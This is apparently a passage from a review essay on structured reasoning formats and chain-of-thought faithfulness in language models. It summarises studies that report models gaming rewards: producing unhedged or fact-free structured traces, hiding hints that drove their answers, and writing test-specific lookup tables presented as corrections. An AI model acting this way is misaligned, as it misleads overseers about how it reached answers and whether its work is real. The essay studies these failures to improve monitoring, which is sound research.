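Another option is to reward the structure of an argument without checking the facts. Kim and Yang (2026), in *TRACE*, base such a reward on the philosopher Stephen Toulmin's scheme, which divides an argument into six parts. In the tenant's case, they could be:

- Claim, the conclusion: the notice was late.
- Data, the facts: the tenant posted the letter on 29 May, and the term ends on 30 June.
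- Warrant, the reasoning that connects the data to the claim: a letter posted that day arrives 29 days before the end, and the lease requires 30.
- Backing, the support for the warrant: clause 14.
- Qualifier, the degree of certainty: "almost certainly".
- Rebuttal, an exception or counterargument: the landlord may have agreed to shorter notice.

Kim and Yang add two labels from the psychology of how people supervise their own thinking. Monitoring covers remarks such as "Wait, I need to recount", and evaluation covers judgements of whether a result is right. A small classifier labels each sentence, and the trace's score is

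TRACE = 0.7 × V + 0.3 × C

V measures how closely each sentence's labels match an approved list. C rises with the share of good transitions, such as from warrant to claim, and falls with the share of bad ones, such as from one expression of doubt to another.

Kim and Yang acknowledge that the score doesn't measure factual correctness. For example, if a tenant gave notice too late, a trace could still say, "Clause 14 requires 30 days' notice. The tenant's notice was in time. That is correct." If the classifier labels these sentences as backing, claim and evaluation, V and C are both 1, so the trace gets full marks for a false conclusion. The correct sentence "I think the notice was late" gets only 0.5 for V because it is a claim with a qualifier. The classifier is also less reliable on some labels, particularly warrants, which it often confuses with neighbouring categories.

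The reward still seems to help when combined with others. Kim and Yang trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on GSM8K with rewards for correct answers and for length, and it solved 77.9% of the test problems. Adding TRACE to the reward raised this to 84.7%. They didn't test whether the traces became more grounded or more faithful.

Without the accuracy reward, the model exploited the score. When trained on TRACE alone, it produced a single claim with minimal evidence and no hedging. When a length reward was added, it produced well-structured reasoning that had nothing to do with the facts. TRACE by itself therefore works like a more detailed format reward, one that requires certain kinds of sentence instead of certain headings.

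(Across 39 benchmarks, TRACE scores correlated with accuracy at 0.74, where 1 would be a perfect match. That figure probably flatters the score, because Kim and Yang chose the good and bad transitions by searching for the set that correlated best with benchmark accuracy.)

### A true claim may not be the reason for the answer

Even if a program confirms every claim in a trace, the model may have chosen its answer for another reason. The tenant's trace that hides the solicitor's influence would pass every check described so far, and a process reward would reinforce it.

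Checks are more useful when the hidden influence points to a wrong answer. Suppose the solicitor had said that the notice was in time. To agree with him, the model would have to get a date wrong, misquote the clause or contradict its own count, and a program could catch any of these. Checking claims therefore limits the harm a hidden influence can do, even if it doesn't reveal the influence. It helps less when the question calls for judgement. If both sides have good arguments, the model can follow the solicitor by listing three arguments for the landlord and one for the tenant, all of them true.

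Kim and colleagues tested whether the chess model's answer depended on its trace. They changed the ranking of the candidate moves by altering their stated chances of winning, then let the model choose a move. The model trained with the full method changed its move in 93.6% of positions, compared with 41.5% for the outcome-only model. When they instead replaced the move named in the trace's conclusion, the figures were 83.6% and 57.8%. The 41.5% figure is unsurprising because the outcome-only model often left out the chances of winning or gave every move nearly the same chance.

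This is strong evidence that the process reward increased the answer's causal dependence on the figures, but it doesn't show where the figures came from. The consistency reward trains the model to play the move with the highest stated chance of winning. A model could therefore choose a move first and then write the highest figure next to it, and altering the figures would still change its answer. The outcome-only model found the best move almost as often with much worse figures, so finding it evidently doesn't require accurate figures. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane also found that tests that edit the text can overstate dependence. Neither chess test adds a hint to the prompt, so neither tests whether the model would disclose using one.

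### When rewarding a trace is safe

If checking facts can't establish faithfulness, a developer might reward signs of it directly. Sivakumaran, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Balancing Faithfulness and Performance in Reasoning via Multi-Listener Soft Execution*, tried two ways to do this with free-form traces. Their main method, REMUL, is based on the idea that a trace is more faithful if other models can follow it to the same answer. The model in training writes a trace, and the training program cuts it off after 25%, 50% and 75% of its lines. Three other models each continue the trace from every cut. The reward is the number of these nine continuations that reach the original model's answer, whether or not that answer is right.

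They also trained a version with a reward for citing a hint, which is the behaviour the hint test measures. The table shows their results for Qwen3-14B, averaged over four sets of reasoning problems. The last column shows how sensitive the answers were to mistakes planted in the trace, and higher values mean the answers depended more on the trace.

| Training | Right answers | Cited the hint | Dependence on the trace |
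|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.3% | 65.9% | 0.697 |
| Reward for correct answers | 54.0% | 63.6% | 0.680 |
| Reward for agreement with other models | 48.1% | 69.9% | 0.739 |
| Both rewards added together | 49.8% | 63.7% | 0.697 |
| Reward for citing the hint | 46.4% | 78.4% | 0.672 |
| REMUL | 53.0% | 68.4% | 0.728 |

Rewarding the model for citing hints raised citations by more than 12 points, but its answers then depended slightly less on its trace. On the hint test alone, this training would have looked the most successful. Sivakumaran and colleagues detect citations by searching for particular words, so the model may have learned to produce those words more often.

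Optimizing the sum of the agreement and correctness rewards left both accuracy and hint citations lower than before training. In the training curves, the correctness reward stagnates when the two are combined, although it rises when used alone. REMUL therefore trains for them separately, using GRPO for agreement and then SFT on the final answers only, not on the text of the trace.

This improved all three measures, though the gains are small. On the smallest test, which has 120 questions, the accuracy gain amounts to two or three questions. The SFT stage also carries a risk, because it teaches the model to give the right answer after any trace it has written, even one that points to a different answer. Dependence on the trace did fall slightly between the two stages, from 0.739 to 0.728.

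Whether a trace reward is safe depends partly on how it relates to the reward for the answer. The two may support each other, as when the correct answer follows from the dates and a model that learns to calculate the arrival date also answers more questions correctly. They may also be unrelated. For example, a model rewarded for including headings can add them regardless of how it reached its answer.

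The two rewards may also conflict. Suppose the solicitor wrote the answer key, so following his opinion earns a high score, but the trace reward deducts points for relying on outside opinions. The model then scores best by following his opinion without mentioning it in the trace. Training therefore encourages the model to conceal his influence, even though nobody asked it to.

Rewards for true chess claims and supported steps mostly help the answer reward, or at least do not harm it, since accuracy stayed level or improved. TRACE's preference for unhedged claims is riskier. An unsure model loses points for expressing doubt, and the easiest way to recover them is to leave the doubt out. That may be why hedging disappeared when TRACE was the only reward.

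The failed combination of rewards in Sivakumaran and colleagues' experiment is a milder problem, because the two rewards competed during training but neither encouraged the model to hide anything. A conflict that rewards concealment could be harder to notice. In the solicitor example, both rewards would rise together and the training would appear to be going well. To detect the problem, a developer would need a test that the training didn't reward. The planted mistakes were a test of this kind, and they exposed the weakness of training a model to cite hints.

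## The view that a fixed order costs accuracy

On the hardest mathematics problems, ReFIne's models scored lower than their Plain versions. Critics of fixed formats expect such losses. They argue that a model has to track the format while solving the problem, that it may avoid approaches that risk breaking the format, and that a set order can force it to conclude before it has finished reasoning. The claim goes back to *Let Me Speak Freely?* (Tam, Wu and colleagues, 2024), which found that strict output formats could hinder reasoning tasks but help with classification.

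Later experiments suggest that accuracy falls for three separate reasons: the model has to follow the required syntax, its search is restricted during training, and the format puts the answer first. Only the third is about order, while the other two would arise with any strict format, and each has its own remedy.

### The burden of syntax

In *The Format Tax*, Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) compared ten models' answers to questions in free text with their answers in JSON and three other formats. JSON is a text format that programs use to exchange data, and it has strict rules for where named fields, quotation marks and brackets go. The templates put a reasoning field before the answer field, so the models could still reason before answering.

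All six open-weight models lost accuracy on average across tests of mathematics, science and logic. When the prompt only asked for the format, the average loss ranged from 0.9 points for Olmo-3.1-32B to 6.6 for Qwen3-8B. Among the closed models, the older GPT-5-nano lost 5.2 points, while Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4-nano gained 1.2 to 2.5 points.

Most of the accuracy loss came from asking the models for a format. Constrained decoding raised the share of valid outputs from the open-weight models from 55.7% to 92.2%, but their accuracy changed little, from 57.3% to 55.7%. Their accuracy in free text was 61.5%. The models also tended to write less in a required format, and right answers turned wrong most often where the length changed most. In an extreme case, constrained decoding in XML lowered GPT-5.4-nano's accuracy by 59 points because the model filled the answer field with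 placeholders such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints."

Fan (2026), in *Capacity, Not Format*, used a longer JSON template that resembles ReFIne's sections. It has fields for the model's understanding of the problem, the known values, the approach, the worked steps with checks, and the answer. As a control, Fan prompted for the same content in ordinary prose. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on 100 competition mathematics problems, averaged over three runs.

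| Model | Free reasoning | Same content in prose | Same content in JSON |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 89.3 | 89.0 | 88.7 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 88.7 | 80.7 | 52.5 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 62.3 | 53.7 | 34.3 |

Fan included the prose column to rule out prompt length as the cause. That column may be more useful for deliberation formats, since plain headings need no brackets or quotation marks. Asking for the extra content lowered the scores of Haiku and GPT-4o-mini by 8 or 9 points, and the JSON syntax lowered them by a further 28 and 19 points respectively.

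Fan argues that a format does harm when the model has little capacity to spare. Sonnet and Haiku were about equally accurate when they reasoned freely, but on problems that both solved, Sonnet used a median of 94 tokens and Haiku used 665. As a result, 49% of Haiku's JSON answers hit the 2,048-token limit. With a limit of 8,192 tokens, its accuracy rose to 84.0%, so the shorter limit caused most of its loss in accuracy.

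GPT-4o-mini never hit the limit, and raising it barely helped. Fan proposes that keeping track of fields and brackets competes with the mathematics. A comparison of templates fits this idea. GPT-4o-mini got 58.3% right with a single reasoning field, almost the same as without a format, but only 36.3% with the full template. However, the full template is also longer and asks for more content, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the syntax.

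The evidence that stronger models avoid the accuracy loss is weaker than the table suggests. On 133 AIME problems, Claude Opus 4.7 fell from 96.2% to 91.0% under JSON, a net loss of seven problems that could be due to chance. Sonnet's result is also uncertain. In a separate batch it scored 93% with the full template, but it scored only 60% and 63% in two later reruns. Fan attributes the drop to changes in how the provider served the model, because Sonnet's scores in the other conditions stayed stable. But only the scores with the heaviest format fell, so that format may have begun to reduce accuracy for the model as it was then served. As counterevidence, Fan cites a causal analysis by Yuan and colleagues (2026) that found no effect of format in 43 of 48 scenarios.

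Both studies recommend reasoning first and formatting afterwards. When Lee and colleagues let the open-weight models answer freely and then reformat the answer in a second step, accuracy returned to the free-text level or above in nearly every case. Letting a model think in a separate trace before it wrote the formatted answer also removed most of the loss on reasoning tasks, though it made some results worse. Fan used a single prompt that told the model to think first and then fill in the JSON, which recovered about 80% of the lost accuracy for Haiku and 87% for GPT-4o-mini. The GPT-4o-mini result is better evidence that reasoning and formatting compete, because the token limit caused most of Haiku's loss.

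### Restricted search during training

A format can also affect what a model learns. Zhou, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *MEM1*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model to answer two questions at a time by searching Wikipedia. The model had to put its notes, search queries and answers between different markers. One version received rewards only for right answers. Another also received a penalty of −1, and lost its turn, whenever it misused the markers.

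The version with the penalty learned faster but finished with an exact-match score of 0.466, compared with 0.709 for the version without it. Each right answer earns one point, so the maximum is 2. The penalized version also wrote less, with an average peak of 515 tokens compared with 640. Zhou and colleagues suspect that the format reward kept the model from exploring better ways to reason.

Without the penalty, the model still had a reason to follow the format, because an answer with mismatched markers scored 0. The penalty made a formatting error score lower than a wrong answer, and every search gives the model another chance to make such an error. Even without the penalty, the model went through a phase in which it searched less while its reward rose, perhaps to avoid errors, before it learned to search more again. A larger penalty could plausibly keep a model in that phase, which would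 explain both the fast start and the poor finish.

*FrameThinker* (2025), which trains models to examine long videos in several steps, describes the same problem. When the format reward was about as large as the accuracy reward, the model learned to answer immediately, even by guessing, because any further action risked a formatting error. The developers therefore dropped the format reward.

*SimpleRL-Zoo* (2025) finds that a format reward can also discourage good reasoning. Many base models can't follow a format at first, so the reward penalises correct answers that are badly presented. SFT on the format before reinforcement learning should largely prevent this, but it may not be enough, because Qwen-2.5-7B followed the format from the start and still did worse later in training.

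Other projects needed the format reward. In *SSRL* (2025), which trains models to search their own knowledge, it improved results on every benchmark and kept outputs from growing drastically longer. The trillion-parameter model in *Ring-Zero* (2026) exploited a loose format by adding endless garbled text after its answer, so its developers gave credit only to outputs that ended properly. *PrAg-PO* (2026) describes another way to prevent this, a limit of fewer than 70 characters after the answer, but that limit could make training collapse early. Simple added rewards often worked best.

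MEM1's result is therefore a reason for caution about a particular kind of penalty, but it doesn't show how much format rewards reduce accuracy in general. All these formats also consist of only a few markers. A format with six sections gives an untrained model more ways to fail, but ReFIne showed that a model rarely fails once it has learned the format from examples.

### Answers that come before the reasoning

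A language model can't go back and change a word it has written, so if a format puts the conclusion first, the reasoning that follows can't affect it. Lawyers avoid this problem when they use CREAC, the legal template that opens with the conclusion, because they work out the answer before they start writing. A model that starts writing without any earlier reasoning has to state its conclusion before it has worked out the answer.

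Jo (2026), in *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning*, tested a fixed order of reasoning steps on one question, in which someone who wants to wash their car asks whether to walk or drive to a car wash 100 metres away. The correct answer is to drive, because the car has to be there. With a ten-line prompt that told it to go through the situation, task, action and result in that order, Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered correctly in all 100 trials. Jo then put the same four steps in an interview-coaching product's prompt, which has more than 60 lines and includes instructions such as "Lead with specifics". The model answered correctly in 0 of 20 trials with one user profile and 6 of 20 with another.

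Jo concludes that the added instructions made the model commit to an answer before it reasoned. In one response from a separate manual test, the model began with "Short answer: Walk." It then went through the four steps, noticed that the car had to be at the car wash, and finally recommended driving.

That response shows how an early answer can go wrong, but it probably isn't typical of the failures. In the main experiment, the model didn't mention that the car had to be there in any of the 20 trials with the first profile, and mentioned it in only 7 of 20 with the second, so in most trials it never produced the reasoning that would have corrected the answer. The longer prompt also asked for answers of 30 to 60 words and had the model play a job candidate, and either instruction could have cut the reasoning short. The experiment, which tested one question on one family of models, shows that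 a longer prompt can undo the benefit of a structured one, but not how much of that loss came from the order.

In Fan's results, a JSON template with only an answer field reduced GPT-4o's accuracy to 17%, and adding a reasoning field raised it to 58.7%. This shows how much the answer can depend on the text before it. It doesn't directly test a conclusion-first order, because the shorter template left out reasoning altogether.

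A fixed order can also keep a model from committing to an answer before it has reasoned. On logic puzzles, Lee and colleagues noticed that when the order was not fixed, Nemotron-3-Nano often filled in a table of answers before working through the clues. The JSON template made it reason first, and its accuracy rose.

The format in the tenant's case avoids the main danger by putting the conclusion last. But it puts the arguments before the grounding, so the model argues about the dates before it quotes clause 14. If it misreads the clause in the arguments, quoting it correctly afterward won't help unless the model revises its argument. A developer could reduce this risk by putting the quotation before the arguments.

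### Where structure helped

*SARI* (Wen, Guo and colleagues, 2025) directly compared two trained formats in Qwen2-Audio-7B, an audio model taught to answer multiple-choice questions about sounds, music and speech. One version wrote four sections (planning, a description of the audio, reasoning and a summary), and the other reasoned in free form. The table shows the percentage of right answers on the main test.

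| Training | Four sections | Free form |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO only | 59.53 | 62.05 |
| SFT only | 56.18 | 54.35 |
| SFT, then GRPO | 63.58 | 63.65 |
| SFT, then GRPO from easy to hard questions | 65.55 | 63.68 |

The sections raised accuracy only when training combined SFT and GRPO and moved from easy to hard questions. A second model, Qwen2.5-Omni, gave a similar result with that training, scoring 67.08% with the sections and 65.90% without them. With SFT and GRPO but no such ordering, accuracy was the same with or without the sections. With GRPO alone, the sections lowered accuracy, perhaps because the model didn't fill them with useful reasoning. In one sample output, it wrote "Begin thinking" under planning and "Thinking about the options" under the description of the audio.

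Wen and colleagues think that writing down the sounds before analysing them makes the model less likely to overlook a detail. That is plausible for audio, but the structured traces were also longer, which might explain a gain of one or two points. The results are evidence against the idea that sections always reduce accuracy. They also fit poorly with Fan's account, in which small models should suffer most. *ThinkPatterns-21k* (2025), which Wen and colleagues cite, found that structured thinking helped smaller models, while larger ones did better without it.

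Structure also seems to help more when a question has several parts. JSON raised Haiku's accuracy by 15 points on Fan's multiple-choice law questions, where the model went through the options one at a time. It lowered accuracy by 13 points on physics questions, which need a continuous derivation. These figures come from single runs of 100 questions each.

Prakash (2026), in *From Debate to Deliberation*, found that the effect of structure on groups of AI agents also depended on the task. Four agents with assigned roles went through fixed phases, using set types of contribution such as proposals and challenges, while another four debated freely. An AI judge scored the decisions from 1 to 10. Across 45 tasks, the structured groups scored 0.49 points higher, with a 95% interval from −0.10 to 1.12, so the overall difference could be due to chance.

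On the 40 non-routine tasks, the structured groups scored 0.95 points higher than free debate, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. About three-fifths of that gain came from ten software design tasks, on which free debate did unusually badly. On the five routine tasks, the structured groups scored 3.19 points lower. A single agent also beat the structured groups by 0.60 points overall while using about 1/62 of the tokens. The groups did better than the single agent only on tasks that required combining partial information from several perspectives. The experiment used prompts to impose a procedure on groups, so it is only an analogy for training one model to follow a format. The judge's scores also measure the quality of the written decision, not faithfulness.

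### When the form is a summary

Reasoning first and formatting afterwards protects accuracy because the format has less influence on the reasoning. Lee and colleagues found that models with a separate thinking trace reasoned much as they would have without a required format. The length of the trace depended mainly on the question, and no more than 3% of its sentences mentioned formatting. Such a model has usually reached an answer before it starts writing the required sections.

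This removes the main reason for expecting structure to improve faithfulness. If the model has already done the derivation elsewhere, ReFIne's facts and plan sections can only summarize it, not guide it. Developers may therefore have to choose between a format that shapes the reasoning, at some risk to accuracy, and one that describes it afterward.

The examples used in SFT can create the same gap. Qwen2.5-72B wrote the traces for *SARI* in both styles, and its prompt included the correct answer and an instruction not to reveal this. A model that imitates these traces learns to write reasoning that appears to lead to an answer, though the model that wrote the examples already had the answer.

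A summary can still be faithful, but testing this requires changing the earlier trace and checking whether both the answer and the form change to match. Changing only the facts section may leave the answer as it was, because the answer came from the trace. That result would show that the section didn't produce the answer, but it wouldn't show that the section misreports what did. A researcher should also add a hint to the question and check for it first in the trace and then in the form.

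In the tenant's case, the model might write in its free trace, "The solicitor says it was late, and he has probably checked, so I'll go with that." It might then correctly fill in the form's sections for the issue, arguments, grounding and conclusion, using the dates and clause 14. The free trace discloses the solicitor's influence, but the form has no section for it. If the landlord's agent sees only the form, the agent won't see the sentence that explained the model's answer.

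## Do the written sections determine the answer?

A format can guide a model's answer if it shapes the reasoning from the start, but not if the model fills it in after reasoning elsewhere. The four views disagree most about whether a format that shapes the reasoning does guide the answer. If the model derives its answer from the sections, correcting an error in a section should correct the answer. If it takes the answer directly from the question, the sections can be true, grounded and consistent with each other without affecting the answer.

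### An ideal from self-driving cars

Research on robots has produced an exact statement of what it would mean for the sections to determine the outcome. Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, study models that drive a car from camera images and write their reasoning in a fixed format. The model describes the scene, justifies its next move and names a manoeuvre, such as yielding or keeping to the lane. It then outputs the path the car should follow. Write o for what the camera shows, z₁, z₂ and z₃ for the three sections, and a for the path. In the ideal case,

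p(z₁, z₂, z₃, a | o) = p(z₁ | o) × p(z₂ | z₁) × p(z₃ | z₂) × p(a | z₃)

Each section depends only on the one before it, and the path depends only on the named manoeuvre. If someone overwrites "lane keeping" with "turn right", the car should turn right, whatever the camera shows.

An ordinary language model follows a different formula:

p(z₁, z₂, z₃, a | o) = p(z₁ | o) × p(z₂ | z₁, o) × p(z₃ | z₁, z₂, o) × p(a | z₁, z₂, z₃, o)

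Here o appears in every term, because the model computes each new word from everything before it, including the original input. Adding headings doesn't change this. Training could in principle teach the model to ignore o when it writes a, but a format reward doesn't encourage this. A reward for good driving may even discourage it, since the camera image often contains useful details that the sections leave out. In the tenant's case, too, the solicitor's line is still in the prompt when the model writes its conclusion, so the model can use it whatever arguments it has written.

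Foutter and colleagues show that consistent traces are necessary but not sufficient for a model to meet the ideal. A model could choose the path from the camera image and write three sections to match. In a preliminary study, an annotator compared the outputs of an existing model, Alpamayo, on 200 driving scenes before and after reinforcement learning. The predicted paths often improved even where the written reasoning stayed the same or got worse, as one would expect if the paths depend partly on something other than that reasoning.

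Since the ideal is hard to train for, they trained a critic to check five links for consistency, such as whether the justification fits the scene and whether the path fits the manoeuvre, and used its score as a reward in GRPO. The model was trained on American roads and tested on German ones. With the critic's reward, all five links were consistent in 61.4% of cases, compared with 43.4% when the model was trained on path accuracy and format alone, but the path error was about 4% higher. Gemini judged these results and had also labelled the critic's training data, so the gain may partly reflect Gemini's standards.

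Another test used 66 scenes with hazards such as a falling cyclist edited in. The model trained with the critic recognised the hazard and changed its path accordingly in five scenes (7.6%), compared with three (about 4.5%) for the other models. These counts are too small to show that consistent reasoning makes a model respond better to rare events.

Applied literally, the ideal is also too strict for most deliberation formats. In the tenant's trace, the grounding section, just before the conclusion, quotes clause 14 but doesn't give the date of posting. A conclusion that depended on this section alone could not establish whether the notice was late. To meet the ideal, each section would have to repeat everything the later ones need. The completeness condition of Jia and colleagues is looser, since the answer may depend on the whole trace, but not directly on the prompt.

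Even the looser condition has a drawback, because rereading the question lets a model catch its own mistakes. ReFIne's 8B model did this when it recovered from altered numbers in its early sections. A driving model that overlooks a cyclist in its description should be able to look again. An auditor needs the trace to record the correction and the reason for it.

### The same model with and without a step format

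Liu, Zhang and Lei (2026), in *Reasoning in Two Dimensions*, provide the most direct comparison of dependence with and without a prescribed format. They gave Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct competition mathematics problems from the MATH dataset. In the main experiment, the prompt required numbered steps, each with a subgoal, the reasoning and a result. In a further experiment, the model could format its reasoning freely but had to end with a line for the final answer.

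Their measure compares the steps that an answer logically needs with the steps that affect the model's prediction of it. Another model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, reads the trace and lists the smallest set of earlier steps that each step requires. In the tenant's case, "late" might require only the step that counts 29 days. The researchers then compute the model's probabilities for each token of the answer when its input contains the question with all the earlier steps, with only the required ones, and with none.

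D₁ is the difference between the first two conditions, which measures dependence on steps the answer shouldn't need. D₂ is the difference between the last two, which measures dependence on the steps it does need. (Both are KL divergences, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another.) The score is

unfaithfulness = D₁ / (D₁ + D₂)

If leaving out the unneeded steps gives a D₁ of 0.1 and leaving out the needed ones gives a D₂ of 0.9, the score is 10%. The researchers calculate this score for the answer alone and for the whole trace. They also repeat the test with a private note in the prompt saying that an expert agrees with the model's original answer and telling the model not to mention this.

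| Unfaithfulness on MATH | With the step format | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Answer | 3.14% | 9.18% |
| Whole trace | 17.65% | 27.84% |
| Answer, with the private note | 5.01% | 18.47% |
| Whole trace, with the private note | 17.24% | 26.96% |

On this measure, the format cut unfaithfulness by about two-thirds in the answer and by more than a third in the whole trace. The private note also raised the answer's score much less when the model used the format.

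Liu and colleagues offer the second experiment only as a check that their measure works on free text, and the two columns cover somewhat different sets of questions. The difference in questions alone probably doesn't explain the gap. On another selection of the formatted answers, the scores were 2.82% and 19.16%, and using a different model to list the required steps changed the whole-trace score by less than two points.

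A more serious problem is that the two kinds of trace were divided into steps differently. Qwen wrote the formatted traces in steps, each ending in a clear result, while DeepSeek V4 Pro split the unformatted traces into steps afterwards. If a split separates a formula from the sentence that defines its symbols, the model's predictions will depend on that sentence even when the logic doesn't. Some of the gap may therefore arise because formatted steps are more self-contained, which helps a reader but doesn't make them faithful.

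The measure also can't detect an answer that comes directly from the prompt. Suppose the model writes "late" because of the solicitor, whatever its steps contain. Removing steps then changes almost nothing, so D₁ and D₂ are both close to zero, and their ratio reveals little about the solicitor's influence. The format increased the answer's dependence on the right steps relative to the wrong ones, but the experiment doesn't establish how much the answer depended on the steps overall.

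This comparison varies the prompt, not the training. In the same study's closest thing to a training test, the researchers fine-tuned a smaller model, Qwen3-4B, on those of its own answers that were correct and followed the step format. Its whole-trace unfaithfulness rose instead, from 17.3% to 19.8% on MATH, and stayed at about 22% on a harder set of problems. They then removed steps that didn't lead to the answer and added a loss term that trains the model to predict each step from the required steps alone. This version's unfaithfulness on MATH was 18.3%, better than with ordinary fine-tuning but no better than before training. A format may therefore help when a prompt asks for it, but further training on correct examples in that format may add nothing.

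### Planting a flawed argument in the trace

*RFEval* (Han, Lee and Do, 2026) tests whether a model's answer depends on its written reasoning by changing that reasoning. For each of 7,186 problems in seven areas, OpenAI's o3 wrote a plausible but flawed argument for a particular wrong answer. The researchers insert this argument just after the marker that opens the tested model's reasoning, so the model continues as if it had written the argument itself. They use only cases where the inserted argument disagrees with the model's own reasoning on the same problem.

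In the tenant's case, the model first concludes that the notice was late. The planted text might say that a letter posted on 29 May arrives on 31 May, exactly 30 days before the end of the term, so the notice was in time. The model then writes further reasoning, sometimes an explanation, and an answer. Again using o3, the researchers identify which answer each part supports and apply two tests:

- Stance consistency: each part supports the same answer as the text before it, or else points out what was wrong with that text and changes course.
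- Causal influence: the new reasoning or the new answer differs from the one the model gave without the planted argument.

The model counts as faithful on a problem if the planted argument influences it and its outputs are consistent both with and without that argument. A model that accepts 31 May and answers "in time" passes, although its answer is wrong. A model that ignores the planted argument and answers "late" without comment fails. Han and colleagues call this a silent correction.

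The definition handles open corrections badly. Suppose the model writes, "29 May plus three days is 1 June, so the notice was late after all." An auditor would want to read this, and it passes the consistency test. But the reasoning and the answer are now the same as they were without the planted argument, so by the definition there was no causal influence and the model fails. A model that is good at finding mistakes could therefore get a low score for correcting them openly. However, most failures across the 12 open-weight models tested came from inconsistency after the planted argument, so this flaw is probably not the main reason for the low scores.

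Those 12 models failed in 49.7% of cases. They did worst on code and mathematics, where they passed 24% and 28% of cases, and best on legal multiple-choice questions, where they passed 70%. Han and colleagues suggest that silent corrections are more common in mathematics because a derivation can't reach a sensible result until the model repairs the planted mistake. In an argument with several defensible conclusions, the model can continue from what it has been given.

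The most relevant results for fixed formats come from two model families whose developers released versions from different stages of training. The table gives the share of cases that passed and, in brackets, the share of problems that could count because the planted argument supported a different answer from the model's.

| Training | MiMo-7B | Olmo-3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 59.3% (0.69) | 65.9% (0.42) |
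| SFT | 60.1% (0.74) | 61.4% (0.70) |
| Reinforcement learning only | 58.7% (0.54) | – |
| SFT, then reinforcement learning | 46.3% (0.72) | 50.9% (0.73) |

SFT roughly preserved faithfulness. Olmo's score fell by 4.5 points, but its base model could be tested on far fewer of the problems, so its scores before and after SFT aren't strictly comparable. Adding reinforcement learning after SFT lowered the score by about 14 points for MiMo and 10 for Olmo, on a similar share of problems. This is probably because SFT trains the model to reproduce whole examples in which the answer normally follows from the reasoning, while typical reinforcement learning rewards the right answer and the surface format. In Kim and colleagues' chess experiments, outcome-only training also made the final move agree less often with the trace, which fits this explanation.

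The MiMo version trained by reinforcement learning alone scored almost the same as the base model, so reinforcement learning evidently doesn't lower faithfulness in every case. The comparison also wasn't a controlled experiment. It used released models, whose training differed in more than the method.

Han and colleagues also used the Open-R1 library's reward for reasoning steps to score traces from four distilled versions of DeepSeek-R1. Consistent traces averaged 0.63 and inconsistent ones 0.67. Consistent traces scored slightly higher for the two larger models, but the differences were small for all four. This kind of reward hardly distinguishes a trace that leads to its answer from one that contradicts it. None of these models was trained to fill in sections such as arguments and grounding, but the result is still a warning for anyone who follows the usual order of teaching a format by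 SFT and then improving accuracy by reinforcement learning. A filler control like Mendi and Bent's would show how much of the measured influence came from the content of the planted argument.

### Weakening the direct route during training

If the trouble is a direct route from the prompt to the answer, a developer can try to keep training from strengthening it. GRPO normally adjusts all the computations that contributed to a rewarded answer, including those that connect the answer directly to the prompt. Jia and colleagues leave the sampling and the rewards as they are and change only this adjustment. They tried four versions:

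- Update mask: when the training program recomputes the answer in order to adjust the weights, it blocks the answer's access to the prompt, so that the answer can draw only on the trace.
- Gradient mask: the program computes the answer as usual, but the adjustment doesn't pass through the direct connections.
- CoT Gradient: only the computations at the words of the trace contribute directly to the change in the weights.
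- FACT: the program disturbs the model's internal representation of the prompt in a direction chosen to do the most harm, so that the model learns to be less sensitive to it.

The clearest test used arithmetic problems with a hint that a Stanford professor had guessed a certain answer. The hint was right 75% of the time, so a model could earn a good reward just by copying it. With ordinary GRPO, Gemma3-1B increasingly followed wrong hints and seldom mentioned them. All four modified versions of GRPO made the hinted value appear in the trace much more often. That result alone couldn't show that the model used what it had written. The researchers also changed the hint in either the prompt or the trace and measured how far the answer's probabilities moved. After ordinary GRPO, changing the prompt had the greater effect. After three of the four modified versions, the effect of changing the trace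 was about as great or greater.

The changes did less to stop the model from taking shortcuts. In a second task, Gemma3-4B had to repair faulty programs and was rewarded for passing visible tests. With every method, it learned to write a lookup table that returned the expected result for each of those tests. Nearly all its programs passed the visible tests, but only about a third passed hidden ones. The trace almost never showed the table after ordinary GRPO but usually did after CoT Gradient. Results were similar for the larger Gemma3-12B.

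One printed example shows the limits of this kind of disclosure. The trace lists some unhandled cases and then gives "a corrected version", which is the lookup table. An auditor who reads the code will recognise the cheat, which is an improvement. But the table is still presented as a correction, so a reader who looks only at the prose will be misled.

The benefit also extended to hints not seen in training. After CoT Gradient on ordinary mathematics problems, Qwen2.5-7B followed wrong hints about as often as it did after ordinary GRPO, and its accuracy without hints was the same. But when the model followed a hint, the trace revealed it about 90% of the time, whereas ordinary GRPO made such traces less and less likely to reveal the hint.

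None of these methods ensures that the written sections alone determine the answer. The masks apply only during training, so the model can read the prompt again when someone uses it. Even during training, the update mask doesn't stop a hint from reaching the answer indirectly. The hint could pass through the internal values that the model computes for the trace without appearing in the text, much as information from Sarwar and colleagues' deleted "try" blocks could survive in the outcomes.

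A format reward checks whether certain text, such as headings, is present, but it doesn't affect which connections produce the answer. Information-flow training changes the update, which affects those connections but doesn't set the layout of the trace. A developer could combine the two by treating the issue, arguments and grounding as the trace and the conclusion as the answer. Those three sections would then have some chance of determining the conclusion, and the headings would help a reader find each part of the reasoning. None of the studies described here has tried this combination.

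### Rewarding traces that predict other answers

Hase and Potts let the model answer directly from the question, without relying on its written reasoning, but reward it for reporting what it did. In their method, counterfactual simulation training, the model answers a question with and without a cue, such as a user's opinion. A second model, the simulator, reads the version with the cue, along with the model's trace and answer, and predicts what the model would answer without the cue. The method rewards traces that lead the simulator to the right prediction.

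In the tenant's case, the simulator would read the solicitor's line, the four sections and the answer "late", then predict what the model would answer without that line. If the model had misread the dates and would otherwise have answered "in time", a trace containing a smooth argument for "late" would mislead the simulator. A trace containing "the dates seem to put the notice in time, but I'll defer to the solicitor" would lead it to the right prediction.

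When a trace fails, an untrained copy of the model rewrites it to include the cue's influence, and the program keeps the rewrite only if the simulator then predicts correctly. Training raises the probability of successful traces and lowers that of failed ones. A trace also fails if it attributes the answer to a cue that made no difference.

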